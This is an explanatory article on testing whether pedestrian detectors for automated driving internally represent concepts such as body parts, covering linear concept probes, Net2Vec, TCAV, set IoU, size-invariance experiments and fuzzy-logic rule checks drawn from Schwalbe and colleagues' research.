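# Checking the internal representations of driving perception networks against domain knowledge

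## What it means to check a perception network's internal representations against domain knowledge

A perception network is a neural network that turns camera, lidar or radar data into a description of the surroundings. In automated vehicles it is often an object detector, which takes an image and returns boxes, each with a class such as "person" or "car" and a confidence score. The detector processes the image through many layers to produce these boxes. Training determines how each layer computes its values, and no engineer decides what any one value represents.

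Domain knowledge is what people know about the driving world independently of the training data, for example that pedestrians have legs, cars have wheels and stop signs are red. To check a network's internal representations against it, an engineer looks for such concepts in the outputs of its intermediate layers, then tests whether they are related in the way the knowledge requires. This agreement is called conformity. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) divides the field into knowledge integration (building knowledge into a model), extraction (reading out what a trained model has learned) and conformity (comparing a model with what people already hold true). A check on internal representations needs some extraction first, because a raw layer output can't be compared directly with a statement such as "pedestrians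 have legs".

Conformity to domain knowledge is different from accuracy. If a detector misses a pedestrian and its layers don't represent the pedestrian's legs either, it conforms to the rule that legs belong to people despite making a dangerous mistake. A detector that represents the legs of a shop-window mannequin but correctly reports no person breaks the same rule.

### The gap between a rule and a detector

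For example, a pedestrian detector whose only output class is "person" might have to satisfy the requirement "limbs belong to a person". This matters for safety because a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van may show only one arm and one leg. *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic and Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) treats a violation of the rule as a sign that the detector may fail under heavy occlusion. In the use case that guides *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (Schwalbe, 2022), the detector can trigger emergency braking, so missing a real pedestrian (a false negative) endangers that pedestrian, while a false alarm endangers the traffic behind.

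A tester cannot check the rule directly from this detector's inputs and outputs. The input is a grid of colour values, and limbs may look like bare skin, dark denim or a reflective strip, so no simple condition on pixel values picks them out. The output contains boxes for persons but not for their parts, because labelling is expensive and detectors therefore learn few classes. The layers in between may well hold information about limbs, but their values are unlabelled, and Schwalbe points out that a single unit usually helps encode several pieces of information at once.

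Existing methods for proving that a network obeys a rule, or for training it to do so, generally require the rule's terms to be among the network's inputs or outputs. An engineer could add a missing term, such as a "limb" class, and retrain the network, but the test would then apply to a different network from the one in the vehicle.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe the same gap mathematically. The state of a network is a point in a vector space whose axes are pixel values and neuron outputs. People reason in another space, whose axes are concepts. An interpretation is a function from the machine's space to the human one, and when that function is linear, they call this linear interpretability. They concede that such a function may fail on some inputs and will never cover every human concept.

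### Layers, activation maps and concepts

Much of the work on this problem concerns convolutional networks. A convolutional layer consists of filters, small patterns of weights that slide across the image or the previous layer's output. Each filter produces one number at each position, so together they produce an activation map, a coarse grid with a vector of numbers at every position. The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, has 256 filters, so each vector in its map contains 256 numbers.

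The coarseness of a layer's grid matters for small things. If a layer reduces an image of 640 by 640 pixels to a grid of 20 by 20, each grid position corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels, and the whole leg of a distant pedestrian fits inside that area.

A concept here is anything a person can name in an image. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) lists whole scenes, objects, object parts, and attributes such as material, texture and colour. The concepts of most interest are those missing from the network's final output, and the standard example is body parts in a pedestrian detector. A set of labelled images defines each concept. For legs, someone marks where the legs are in each image or only notes that they are present. Some concepts have a number as their label, such as the size of a person in the image.

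### How a linear concept model works

A concept model, also called a probe, links the two spaces. It is a small model that predicts a concept from one layer's output while the network stays unchanged. In its usual linear form, it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1.

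Suppose a layer has only three filters, and at one position of the activation map they give the values (2, 0, 1). The concept model for "leg" has the weights (1, −1, 0.5) and the bias −1.5. The sum is

1 × 2 + (−1) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 − 1.5 = 1.0,

and the sigmoid of 1.0 is about 0.73. With a cut-off at 0.5, the model marks this position as "leg". The weights are easy to read. Activity in the first filter speaks for a leg, activity in the second speaks against one, and the third counts half as much as the first. Whether 0.73 also means that 73 of 100 such positions really show a leg is a matter of calibration, the match between stated confidence and the rate of being right, and an ordinary training run does not guarantee it.

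To find the weights, an engineer runs the labelled images through the trained network and stores the activation maps of the chosen layer. An optimiser then adjusts the weights and the bias until the model's outputs match the marked areas as closely as possible. Since the model applies the same weights at every position, its output is a coarse mask, which the engineer enlarges to the size of the image by interpolation. The engineer then measures the quality of the masks on images that were not used for fitting.

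Together, the weights form the concept vector. The model divides the layer's space with a flat boundary and counts only activations on one side as "leg". The concept vector is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the "leg" side, so we can speak of the direction of "leg" in a layer.

There are two reasons to keep the concept model linear. Schwalbe argues on safety grounds that an assessment tool should not add complexity of its own, because that could lead to faulty audit results. The second reason is that a large, flexible concept model could learn to recognise legs from almost any rich set of image features, so its success would be weak evidence of how the network under test had organised them. A linear model is less able to do this, but it can miss a concept that the layer encodes in a nonlinear or conditional way.

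### From single filters to directions

The linear concept model grew out of an older idea, that individual filters might correspond to individual concepts. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tests this idea systematically. It introduces Broden, a dataset that merges five existing collections and labels objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. The method runs a network on these images and records every filter's activation map. To test each filter as a detector for each concept, it sets a threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent of the filter's activations exceed, enlarges the map to image size, and compares the area above the threshold with the area that human annotators marked for that concept.

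The comparison uses a measure that recurs throughout this literature, set IoU (intersection over union over a whole dataset). With M(x) for the predicted area in image x and L(x) for the true area, it is

set IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|,

where both sums run over the images. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. Take two images. In one, prediction and truth overlap in 30 pixels and together cover 60; in the other they do not overlap at all and together cover 30. Set IoU is 30 / 90, or 0.33, whereas the average of the two separate scores would be 0.25. Large instances therefore weigh more than small ones. For a safety check that is a drawback, as a distant pedestrian's leg contributes few pixels.

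Bau and colleagues counted a filter as a detector for a concept when its score exceeded 0.04, a low threshold. They report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. Among the filters in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer that people could interpret, human raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels as descriptive, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 per cent of the automatic labels. The method also depends on its dictionary, Broden, so a filter that responds consistently to something outside it still gets a poor score.

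An experiment by Bau and colleagues bears on whether single filters are worth examining. They rotated the space of the 256 filters at random, which mixes the filters but loses no information, since a later layer can undo the rotation. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent, so the network's individual filters matched human concepts better than random mixtures did. A mixture chosen to represent a given concept might still match it better than any single filter, because the experiment tested only random mixtures.

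Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, made the comparison with chosen mixtures of filters. They warn that focusing on the strongest responses of single filters favours easily interpreted cases and may not represent how the layer behaves on average. Their method learns a weight for every filter, passes the weighted sum through a sigmoid, much as in the example above, and scores the resulting mask by set IoU. A variant allows only a few non-zero weights; *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces* (2023) uses 16, the number Fong and Vedaldi recommend for object concepts. Net2Vec had trouble with concepts that had few examples or covered a small area, as body parts do in street scenes.

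Once every concept has a vector, the vectors can be compared, usually by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For the "leg" vector (1, −1, 0.5) and a second vector (1, 0, 0.5), the dot product is 1.25 and the lengths are 1.5 and about 1.12, which gives roughly 0.75. According to Schwalbe, Fong and Vedaldi found that concepts with similar meanings have vectors with a high cosine similarity. However, a high value doesn't establish what the network has learned. The vectors for "wheel" and "bicycle" could be similar because wheels are parts of bicycles, or because the two appear in the same places in the same photographs.

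TCAV, the method of Kim and colleagues, adds a question about influence. Its name stands for testing with concept activation vectors. The analyst collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images, and trains a linear classifier to separate the layer outputs of the two sets. The vector at right angles to the boundary is the concept vector, here scaled to length 1. Sensitivity is then the gradient of the network's class score with respect to the layer's output, multiplied by the concept vector:

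S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where f(x) is the layer's output for image x, h computes the class score from it, and v is the concept vector. The result tells how fast the score for "zebra" rises if one nudges the layer's output a little in the direction of "stripes". Scaled to length 1, the "leg" vector is about (0.67, −0.67, 0.33). If the gradient of a "person" score is (0.6, 0, 0.3), the sensitivity is 0.5, so a step of 0.01 along the vector raises the score by about 0.005. The TCAV score of a class is the share of its images for which the sensitivity is positive.

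Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of images yields a vector. They therefore repeat the training with different random images, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5, the average score expected from a meaningless direction.

An important difference for driving is that Net2Vec shows where in the image a concept lies, while TCAV in its original form judges the image as a whole. The original TCAV flattens the activation map into one vector, so it has a weight for every filter at every position, whereas Net2Vec has one weight per filter. A rule that ties limbs to persons needs locations, which is partly why Schwalbe chose Net2Vec as the starting point for work on detectors. Measuring sensitivity helps show whether the network uses a piece of information, which a good mask alone cannot establish.

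### What kinds of knowledge a layer can be held to

An engineer can use concept vectors and masks to restate a fair amount of everyday knowledge in measurable form. Most of the examples below come from Schwalbe's work, both alone and with colleagues.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a relevant concept | Body parts indicate pedestrians | Set IoU of a concept model for body parts |
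| Similarity | Arms and legs are both limbs | Cosine similarity of the two vectors, next to that of less related pairs |
| Invariance | A leg is a leg whether near or far | Agreement between concept vectors from near and from distant people |
| Part and whole | Limbs belong to a person; cars usually have wheels | Overlap of part masks with the detector's boxes |
| Spatial relation | A person on top of a bike is usually a cyclist | Relative position of masks and boxes |
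| Physics | Road users usually do not fly | Position of a detection relative to the ground |
| Law | Official traffic signs have fixed colour combinations | Colour concepts next to the predicted sign class |

Presence, similarity and invariance concern only the layer, so a tester can examine them without looking at any detections. The other kinds relate several things in a particular image, some of which may come from the detector's ordinary output. In the limb rule, the predicted boxes determine whether "this position shows a person" is true, and only "this position shows a limb" needs a concept model.

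Many of these examples include the word "usually" because physical and anatomical knowledge about images has exceptions. For instance, a man may jump off a wall, or a car may stand on a lorry. Part-whole rules also tend to hold in only one direction. Every visible leg should belong to a person, or at least to a living thing, but a person can be in view without a leg showing.

Much of what people know about driving applies to tasks other than perception. Wörmann and colleagues divide automated driving into perception, situation interpretation, planning and control. A tester can check whether a perception layer represents "pedestrian" and "crossing", but the rule that a car must give way to a pedestrian on a crossing concerns the car's behaviour, which depends on the planner. Similarly, a layer might represent "wet road", but the planner has to account for the longer braking distance. Legal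 knowledge therefore includes regulations that apply to perception, such as how signs and markings look, as well as regulations on speed, distance and priority that apply to planning.

Schwalbe restricts the thesis to single camera frames, which also excludes rules about how objects move between frames. A network that processes one frame at a time has no way to represent the rule that a lorry cannot jump ten metres sideways from one image to the next. Such rules belong to the tracking stage, which links detections over time.

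### The three steps of a check, and how each can fail

Every check of this type has the same three steps. The engineer identifies how a layer represents a concept, writes the domain knowledge as a formal relation between concepts and outputs, and measures how well the network satisfies that relation on images. An error at any step can look like a defect in the network or hide a real one.

Grounding fails when the concept model does not track the concept. Kim and colleagues trained a vector on pictures of the concept "CEO" and used it to rank images of stripes, and pinstripes ranked highest. The vector had captured what the example pictures had in common, including suits and ties, and "CEO" was only the analyst's label for it. In a street dataset, a "leg" vector might similarly respond to pavement, because legs and pavement appear together.

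The concept model may also perform poorly. Schwalbe reports set IoU values for Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines the objects it finds: 0.44 for eyes and 0.21 for ankles, each with the best cut-off on the best layer tried. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the value for ankles drops to 0.13. The labels may explain part of the shortfall, since Schwalbe made them from marked joints by drawing circles and lines of roughly the right thickness, which differ from the true outline of an ankle. A low value could therefore mean that the layer lacks the concept, that the linear model fails to detect it, that the grid is too coarse or that the reference masks are too crude.

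Formalisation turns the sentence into a formula. Schwalbe and colleagues write the limb rule for each position p in the image:

IsBodyPart(p) → there is a position q such that IsPerson(q) and CloseBy(p, q).

In words, if p shows a body part, then the detector reports a person somewhere close to p. The result of the check depends on choices that the sentence left open. Someone has to set a distance for "close by" and list the body parts, and decide whether a dog's leg or a poster counts. If the detector has a separate class for cyclists, the formula will produce false alarms at every cyclist until the engineer adds that class to the right-hand side.

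In logic, an implication is true whenever its left side is false, so the limb rule holds at every position without a body part. A network with no representation of limbs satisfies the rule everywhere, so satisfying it means little without a separate check that the network represents limbs.

The same property of the arrow distorts scores. Imagine an image with 10,000 positions, 50 of which show the limbs of a pedestrian whom the detector misses completely. The rule still holds at the 9,950 positions where there are no limbs, so a plain average gives 0.995, while an average over the 50 limb positions gives 0. Schwalbe and colleagues recommend the narrower average wherever the rule allows it. They also describe a scoring problem at the edges of people. Interpolation makes the masks from a coarse layer too large, so limbs spill over the border of the person box, causing false breaches of the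 rule. A looser definition of "close by" can prevent some of these. Ignoring isolated positions can also help, but it risks ignoring a small and distant pedestrian.

An engineer can inspect the lowest-scoring images by hand, compare two networks' scores on the same test set, or run the check in the vehicle as a monitor that raises an alarm when a position breaks the rule. Schwalbe and colleagues tried the rule as a monitor on two detectors and found a substantial share of the detectors' errors.

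### Verification, validation and checks on outputs alone

In engineering, verification establishes whether a system meets its stated requirements, while validation establishes whether it is fit for its purpose in the real world, including whether the requirements were the right ones. Showing that a detector conforms to the limb rule on a test set is verification. Measuring conformity cannot show whether a vehicle using the detector hits fewer people, which is a question for validation.

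"Verification" also has a narrower meaning in formal methods, where it is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a defined set. The checks described so far measure agreement only on the images tested, so they are not proofs in this sense, and a new street, a new camera or snowfall may change the result.

Many plausibility checks do not examine a network's layers. For example, a program can reject a "pedestrian" box that floats above the rooftops using only the box itself. Adilova, in the Lamarr Institute's *Plants don't walk on the street*, describes a richer check for networks that assign a class to every pixel. It uses rules with soft truth values, such as that something standing on a pedestrian path near traffic lights is probably a pedestrian. It learns from data how much weight to give each rule and combines the result with the network's own prediction. Initial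 experiments on distorted images showed a positive effect on robustness. However, the set-up took its objects from the ground-truth annotation, and Adilova notes that a real system would have to get them from less reliable sources. If a detector supplies the objects and misses a pedestrian, the rules cannot be applied to that pedestrian.

Checking a network's internal representations can close some of this gap, since a layer may contain evidence of a leg where the final output contains no person. It also gives engineers a specific contradiction to trace, between a concept at a given location and a missing box. Uncertainty estimates can flag unusual inputs and close decisions, but according to Schwalbe and colleagues, they do not detect logical inconsistencies.

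The concept model uses the layers of the network under test, so the internal check can test what that network represents but can miss a pedestrian that the network also misses. If glare or darkness removes all trace of the pedestrian before the chosen layer, the concept model finds no leg, the detector finds no person, and the rule holds, so the check raises no alarm. A separate limb detector with its own camera might catch that case, but it would require a second system, and its alarms would not show what the first network represents.

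## Body parts in pedestrian detection: similarity and size

*Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) fitted concept models for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes to the layers of three trained networks. AlexNet and VGG16 are image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Mask R-CNN is an object detector and was trained on MS COCO, a collection of everyday indoor and outdoor scenes. To Schwalbe's knowledge, nobody had applied concept models to a large object detector before.

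### Two expectations as requirements

The study tested whether related body parts have similar concept vectors and whether a part's representation stays the same however large the person appears. Schwalbe (2022) later stated both properties as safety requirements in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*.

If concept A is more similar to B than to C, the similarity requirement is that A's vector should be closer to B's than to C's. This requires only an ordering, so nobody has to put a number on how similar an arm and a leg are. Schwalbe groups limbs together because they look and behave alike, since an arm or a leg can reach out and suddenly enlarge the space a person takes up, which an eye cannot do. If a layer represents all body parts as equally similar, it has not encoded this difference.

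The size requirement applies a more general rule that a network should be invariant to features that don't matter for its task. If a layer represents the legs of near and distant people differently, the detector may work better at one distance than at another. However, the detector needs information about size to draw a box of the right height. The direction for "leg" should therefore stay the same at every size, but the layer may hold information about size elsewhere.

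### Labels from marked joints

MS COCO has no masks for legs or arms, but its annotators marked keypoints (joints and facial features) on more than 150,000 people. Schwalbe used these to draw masks, with lines between joints for arms and legs, and dots for eyes, hands and feet. The dots for hands and feet were placed at the wrists and ankles. The width of the lines and dots was 2.5% of the person's height in the image, so a person 200 pixels tall had legs 5 pixels wide. Where the person's height was unknown, Schwalbe used the height of the image.

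Many people in photographs sit, bend or stand behind something, so Schwalbe estimated their upright height from whichever body parts had marked keypoints. Artists' rules of proportion relate the face and head to the body, and archaeologists have formulas for a person's height based on a single long bone. These formulas have the form h = s · l + c, where l is the length of the bone and h the height of the person, both in metres. A photograph shrinks both lengths by the same factor, so a bone that is l′ pixels long belongs to a body with a height in pixels of

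h′ = s · l′ · h / (h − c).

The person's real height h is unknown, so Schwalbe set it to 1.7 metres. With the made-up constants s = 2.5 and c = 0.7, a shin 40 pixels long gives a body height of 2.5 × 40 × 1.7 / (1.7 − 0.7) = 170 pixels in the image.

A limb that points towards the camera looks too short, which makes the height estimate too low. Schwalbe therefore calculated a height from every available length and kept the largest result. The procedure worked for about 46 per cent of the annotations. The others had no keypoints, as with very small people and crowds, or only isolated ones, such as a single hand at the edge of the picture. On manual inspection, the estimates were accurate to within about 10 per cent, except for children, whose heights were overestimated because the procedure uses standard proportions. Schwalbe advises against using these labels to train models for critical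 applications.

Schwalbe then sorted people into four size categories and discarded anyone smaller or larger.

| Category | Body height relative to the image | In an image of 400 by 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.20 to 0.38 | 80 to 152 pixels |
| Middle | 0.38 to 0.71 | 152 to 284 pixels |
| Close | 0.71 to 1.33 | 284 to 532 pixels |
| Very close | 1.33 to 2.5 | 532 to 1,000 pixels |

A value above 1 means that the body extends beyond the frame. The experiments used only the far, middle and close categories, which had more than 10,000 training examples and 300 test examples for each body part.

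A pedestrian described as "far" can still be close to the vehicle. If a vehicle's camera covers 40 degrees from top to bottom, a person 1.7 metres tall fills a fifth of the image's height at about 12 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a second. A sharper camera extends the range, since the network works on pixels. With 1,080 rows of pixels, the same person is still 80 pixels tall at a little over 30 metres. Pedestrians further away than that would have been too small for the study.

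### Repairing Net2Vec

Schwalbe started from Net2Vec, which learns a weight for every filter, but its published settings failed on body parts. The average set IoU for object parts in *Net2Vec* is below 0.05, and Schwalbe repeated the experiment with the same result. A model can reach such a score by marking every pixel. The overlap is then the concept's whole area and the union is the whole image, so set IoU equals the share of the image that the concept covers, or 0.04 for a concept that covers 4 per cent.

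The loss, the quantity that training minimises, may be part of the reason. Net2Vec's loss rewards the model for each concept pixel it marks and each background pixel it leaves blank, with weights to balance the two. For a concept that covers 4 per cent of the image, the weights are 0.96 for concept pixels and 0.04 for background pixels. Marking every pixel gives a reward of 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0384. This is half the reward for a perfect mask, which gets another 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384 for leaving the background blank.

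Schwalbe replaced this with the Dice loss,

1 − 2 Σ M · M′ / (Σ M + Σ M′),

where M is the true mask, M′ is the predicted mask and the sums run over the pixels. Here the model earns nothing for blank background. Marking everything gives a loss of 1 − 0.08 / 1.04 = 0.92, close to the worst value of 1, while a perfect mask gives 0.

Schwalbe also reduced the batch size from 64 images to 8, raised the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001, and replaced stochastic gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Five passes through the data were then enough, compared with 30 in Net2Vec. Schwalbe chose the optimiser first, then the batch size and learning rate, and the loss last, so the experiments do not show the effect of each change alone.

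Net2Vec also discards all but the strongest 0.5 per cent of each filter's activations. Finding the exact cut-off requires holding the activations for the whole dataset in memory. For a layer with 256 filters and a 100 by 100 grid, at two bytes per number, this is about 5 megabytes per image, or 500 gigabytes for 100,000 images. Schwalbe dropped the step because leaving it out changed the scores for body parts by less than 0.01 per cent.

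### Which parts resemble each other

With these settings, Schwalbe trained concept models for all five body parts on several layers of each network and compared their vectors by cosine similarity. As expected, arm was close to hand and leg was close to foot, while eye was less similar to the others. No pair had a negative similarity, so no network represented two body parts as opposites. In the later, coarser layers, the vectors were less similar to each other and the concept models scored better.

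The similarity between arm and hand is weaker evidence than it looks because their labels overlap. The "arm" label is a line that ends at the wrist, and the "hand" label is a dot on the wrist, so both concept models have to mark some of the same pixels. The leg and foot labels overlap at the ankle in the same way. Comparing arm with leg is fairer because their labels normally don't overlap. According to Schwalbe's thesis, arm, leg, hand and foot were all more similar to one another than to eye, so the expected order also holds for arm and leg. Shared surroundings may still contribute to this similarity. For example, a hanging hand is next to the thigh, and both may fall into the same grid position in a coarse layer.

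### Near and distant people

To look for a size bias, Schwalbe took the concept models trained on people of all sizes and scored them separately on far, middle and close people. The scores differed, but no more than Schwalbe expected from set IoU, which penalizes boundary errors more heavily on small masks. Suppose a predicted square extends one pixel too far on every side. If the true area is 40 by 40 pixels, the score is 1,600 / 1,764, or 0.91. If it is 4 by 4 pixels, the score is 16 / 36, or 0.44. Lower scores for distant people could therefore come from the measure alone, but they could also reflect a real weakness, and it is hard to tell which because Schwalbe gives no figure for the expected penalty.

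Schwalbe also trained concept models on one size category at a time for AlexNet and VGG16, but not for Mask R-CNN. If a network represented distant legs differently from closer ones, a model trained only on distant legs should do better on them than the general model. Schwalbe found no such advantage, and the restricted training sometimes lowered the score. The networks must therefore represent body parts of different sizes in at least partly the same way. Schwalbe also tried concept models that cover an area about as large as the body part, instead of a single grid position. This improved some scores but rarely changed which layer was best.

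In the best-performing layers, the single-size vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the all-sizes vector. The "far" vector deviated most, even though "far" had more annotations than "close". Schwalbe then used least squares to approximate the all-sizes vector as a weighted sum of the three single-size vectors. Even the best sum had a cosine similarity of no more than 0.95 with the all-sizes vector.

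Schwalbe concluded that the networks' representation of body parts is "mostly size invariant". For Mask R-CNN, the only evidence for this is the comparison of scores, because the single-size vectors came from the two classifiers.

### Testing the conclusion

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. If both vectors have length 1, the single-size vector has a component of length 0.7 along the all-sizes vector and one of almost the same length, 0.71, at right angles to it. The agreement is still far greater than chance would produce, since two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost at right angles. A cosine of 0.95 leaves a component of length 0.31 that no mixture of the three sizes accounts for. In the thesis, Schwalbe suggests two possible reasons for this remainder: the three categories do not cover all the training data, and more varied examples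 may allow a concept model to capture more information.

Some of the difference could also be noise from fitting the models. Andrearczyk, Graziani and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of Scale Equivariance in Internal Representations of CNNs*, compared two linear models fitted to photographs of albatrosses. The cosine between the two models' vectors was 0.41, or 0.66 with a method that keeps few filters. These models predicted object size and learned from 220 images, so the figures do not carry over directly to body parts. A comparable baseline for the 2021 study would be the cosine between two all-sizes models trained on separate halves of the data. If that baseline were 0.98, a value of 0.7 would point to a real difference between sizes, but if it were 0.75, the same value would suggest that size hardly matters.

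Andrearczyk and colleagues found that a deep layer of InceptionV3, another ImageNet classifier, holds information about object size, so it is not fully invariant to size. They averaged each filter's activation map into one number and used a linear model to predict from these averages how much of the picture the object filled. On new albatross photographs, the model explained about 84 per cent of the variation in size, using about 40 of the layer's 1,280 filters. The same model explained 56 per cent for racing cars, so part of the size information is common to very different objects.

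This is compatible with a stable vector for "leg". If one filter responds to legs and another to the size of the person, a concept model that gives weight only to the leg filter has the same output at every size, even though the layer also encodes size. In the thesis, Schwalbe describes a direct test, in which one also fits a vector for size and checks whether it is at right angles to the vector for the body part. The 2021 study compared size categories instead, to avoid depending on a good concept model for size.

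A detector could miss distant people even if its internal representation were fully invariant. The concept models marked legs whether or not Mask R-CNN reported a person there, and the layers after the tested one could still fail to detect a small pedestrian. A tester would need the share of missed people in each size category, taken from the detector's ordinary output, as well as the concept scores.

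### Later tests

In the thesis, Schwalbe moved closer to driving by building body-part models for two versions of SSD, a detector that finds all objects in a single pass. One version was trained on A2D2, Audi's dataset of real driving images, and the other on rendered images from the German research project KI-Absicherung. The best set IoU for legs was 0.20 in the A2D2 detector and 0.28 in the KI-Absicherung detector. For wrists, it was 0.06 and 0.09, respectively. Schwalbe infers that better detectors also represent body parts better. However, the thesis describes the A2D2 detector as the more precise of the two, and its concept scores were lower. The concept labels still came from MS COCO, and Schwalbe did not repeat the size test on these detectors.

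No known study has repeated that test for body parts on a detector trained with street images, or on a transformer, a type of network that relates all regions of an image to one another. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) did similar work with whole objects on six networks, including the transformer detector DETR. They fitted a separate vector for each image, rather than one for the whole dataset, and grouped the vectors by similarity. In different networks, the vectors for "car" formed groups for near, mid-distance and distant cars. A single vector averages over such groups, and according to Mikriukov and colleagues, training it on as few as 50 to 100 images is enough to hide the smaller ones.

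These groups do not yet show a bias in detection. Each vector separates a car from its background in one photograph, so it also reflects the surroundings, which differ between a distant car on an open road and a parked car that fills the frame. The researchers also chose by hand where to divide the groups. Their photographs came from MS COCO and Pascal VOC, which are general collections, and their concepts did not include limbs. Still, the result makes it more plausible that the 45-degree differences between sizes in the 2021 study were not just noise.

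## A logic rule checked inside two pedestrian detectors

The size study examined body parts one at a time. In a later study, Schwalbe and colleagues tested a relation between several body parts and the detector's output, the rule "heads and limbs belong to a person". They used Mask R-CNN again and added EfficientDet D1, a detector about a third as large. They took both networks, already trained on MS COCO, from public collections. The study appears to have remained a preprint. Schwalbe's thesis lists it as a submission to that year's European Conference on Computer Vision, and *Runtime Verification of Computer Vision Deep Neural Networks against Symbolic Constraints*, a University of Lübeck web page on the same line of research, still lists it as a preprint.

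### Where each truth value comes from

As stated earlier, the rule for a pixel p is

IsBodyPart(p) → there is a pixel q such that IsPerson(q) and CloseBy(p, q).

In this study, the left side covers five body parts:

IsBodyPart(p) = IsEye(p) or IsArm(p) or IsWrist(p) or IsLeg(p) or IsAnkle(p).

Neither detector has an output for eyes, arms, wrists, legs or ankles, so the truth values for these five body parts come from linear concept models, each attached to one intermediate layer. The researchers trained these concept models on masks made from marked joints, as in the size study.

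IsPerson comes from the detector's final output. Every pixel inside a predicted person box takes the box's confidence score as its truth value, even if it shows the pavement between the person's feet. Pixels outside all boxes take the value 0. The rule can therefore hold even when the detector makes a serious miss. If a child stands in front of an adult and the detector draws a box around only the adult, the child's arms and legs lie inside that box and satisfy the rule.

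The researchers tried defining CloseBy so that closeness fades gradually with distance. This improved the results for single pixels but needed a lot of memory, so in the main experiments they counted only p itself as close to p. The rule they measured is therefore "a pixel that shows a body part lies inside a person box".

### Truth values between 0 and 1

Ordinary logic needs a cut-off to turn confidence into "true" or "false". With a cut-off of 0.5, a leg detected with confidence 0.51 counts as much as one detected with 0.99. Fuzzy logic avoids this by letting a statement have any truth value from 0 to 1.

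Fuzzy logic replaces "and" with a function called a t-norm. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) lists the conditions a t-norm must meet: the order and grouping of the inputs make no difference, a higher input never lowers the result, and combining a value with 1 leaves it unchanged. For inputs of 0 and 1, the result agrees with ordinary logic. Schwalbe and colleagues compared three standard t-norms. In all of them, "not a" is 1 − a, and "if a then b" can be read as "not a, or b", which logicians call the strong implication.

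At a given pixel, the concept models might give "body part" the value 0.8 while the detector gives "person" the value 0.1. The alarm is one minus the truth value of the rule.

| Logic | a and b | a or b | If a then b (strong) | Rule at 0.8 and 0.1 | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, b) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
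| Product | a · b | a + b − a · b | 1 − a + a · b | 0.28 | 0.72 |

In product logic, for example, "not a body part" is 0.2, and combining this with 0.1 using "or" gives 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.28. Ordinary logic with a cut-off at 0.5 would give the rule a value of 0 and produce a full alarm of 1.

The three logics differ more when several weak signals coincide. Suppose the five concept models give one pixel the values 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Gödel logic takes the largest value, so "body part" gets a truth value of 0.3. Product logic gives about 0.64 and Łukasiewicz logic 0.9, because they let the signals add up. That helps if the models respond to different evidence of the same person, but five slightly noisy models can also produce a strong false signal.

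### Why the form of the implication matters

Fuzzy logic also has a residuated implication, which defines the value of "a implies b" as the largest c for which "a and c" is no greater than b. In product logic, this is b / a, capped at 1. For the pixel above, it gives 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 and therefore an alarm of 0.875, so it looks at least as useful as the strong implication.

The difference appears on background pixels, where both values are close to 0. If a patch of wall has a body-part value of 0.02 and a person value of 0.01, the residuated product implication is 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5, so its alarm is also 0.5, enough to cross the default threshold. The strong product implication is 1 − 0.02 + 0.0002 = 0.98, so its alarm is only 0.02. The residuated form depends on the ratio of the two values, which is mostly noise when both are tiny.

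Schwalbe and colleagues found this in preliminary experiments. They tried to remove the noise by setting concept values below 0.005 to 0, but the residuated form still raised many false alarms. Some of the noise may have been above this limit, like the value of 0.02 for the wall in the example. They used the strong implication for all later experiments.

### Calibrating the concept models

Fuzzy logic makes calibration more important. The rule compares a concept model's confidence with a detector's, which means little if a score of 0.8 corresponds to a different hit rate in each.

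The Dice loss, which had made the body-part models work in the size study, produced poorly calibrated models. Schwalbe and colleagues measured calibration by grouping a model's outputs by confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its actual hit rate. For models trained with the Dice loss on Mask R-CNN, the average gap was only 0.01 because most pixels are easy background, but the gap in the worst group was 0.62.

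The researchers therefore switched to binary cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. This loss discourages overconfidence, because a wrong answer given with 99 per cent confidence has a loss of 4.6, while one given with 60 per cent confidence has a loss of 0.9. The change also affected the masks. For Mask R-CNN, the mean set IoU of the five cross-entropy models, calculated from the published figures, is 0.24 at the usual cut-off of 0.5, slightly below the 0.26 of the Dice models. With the best cut-off for each body part, it rises to 0.30, while the Dice models stay at about 0.26.

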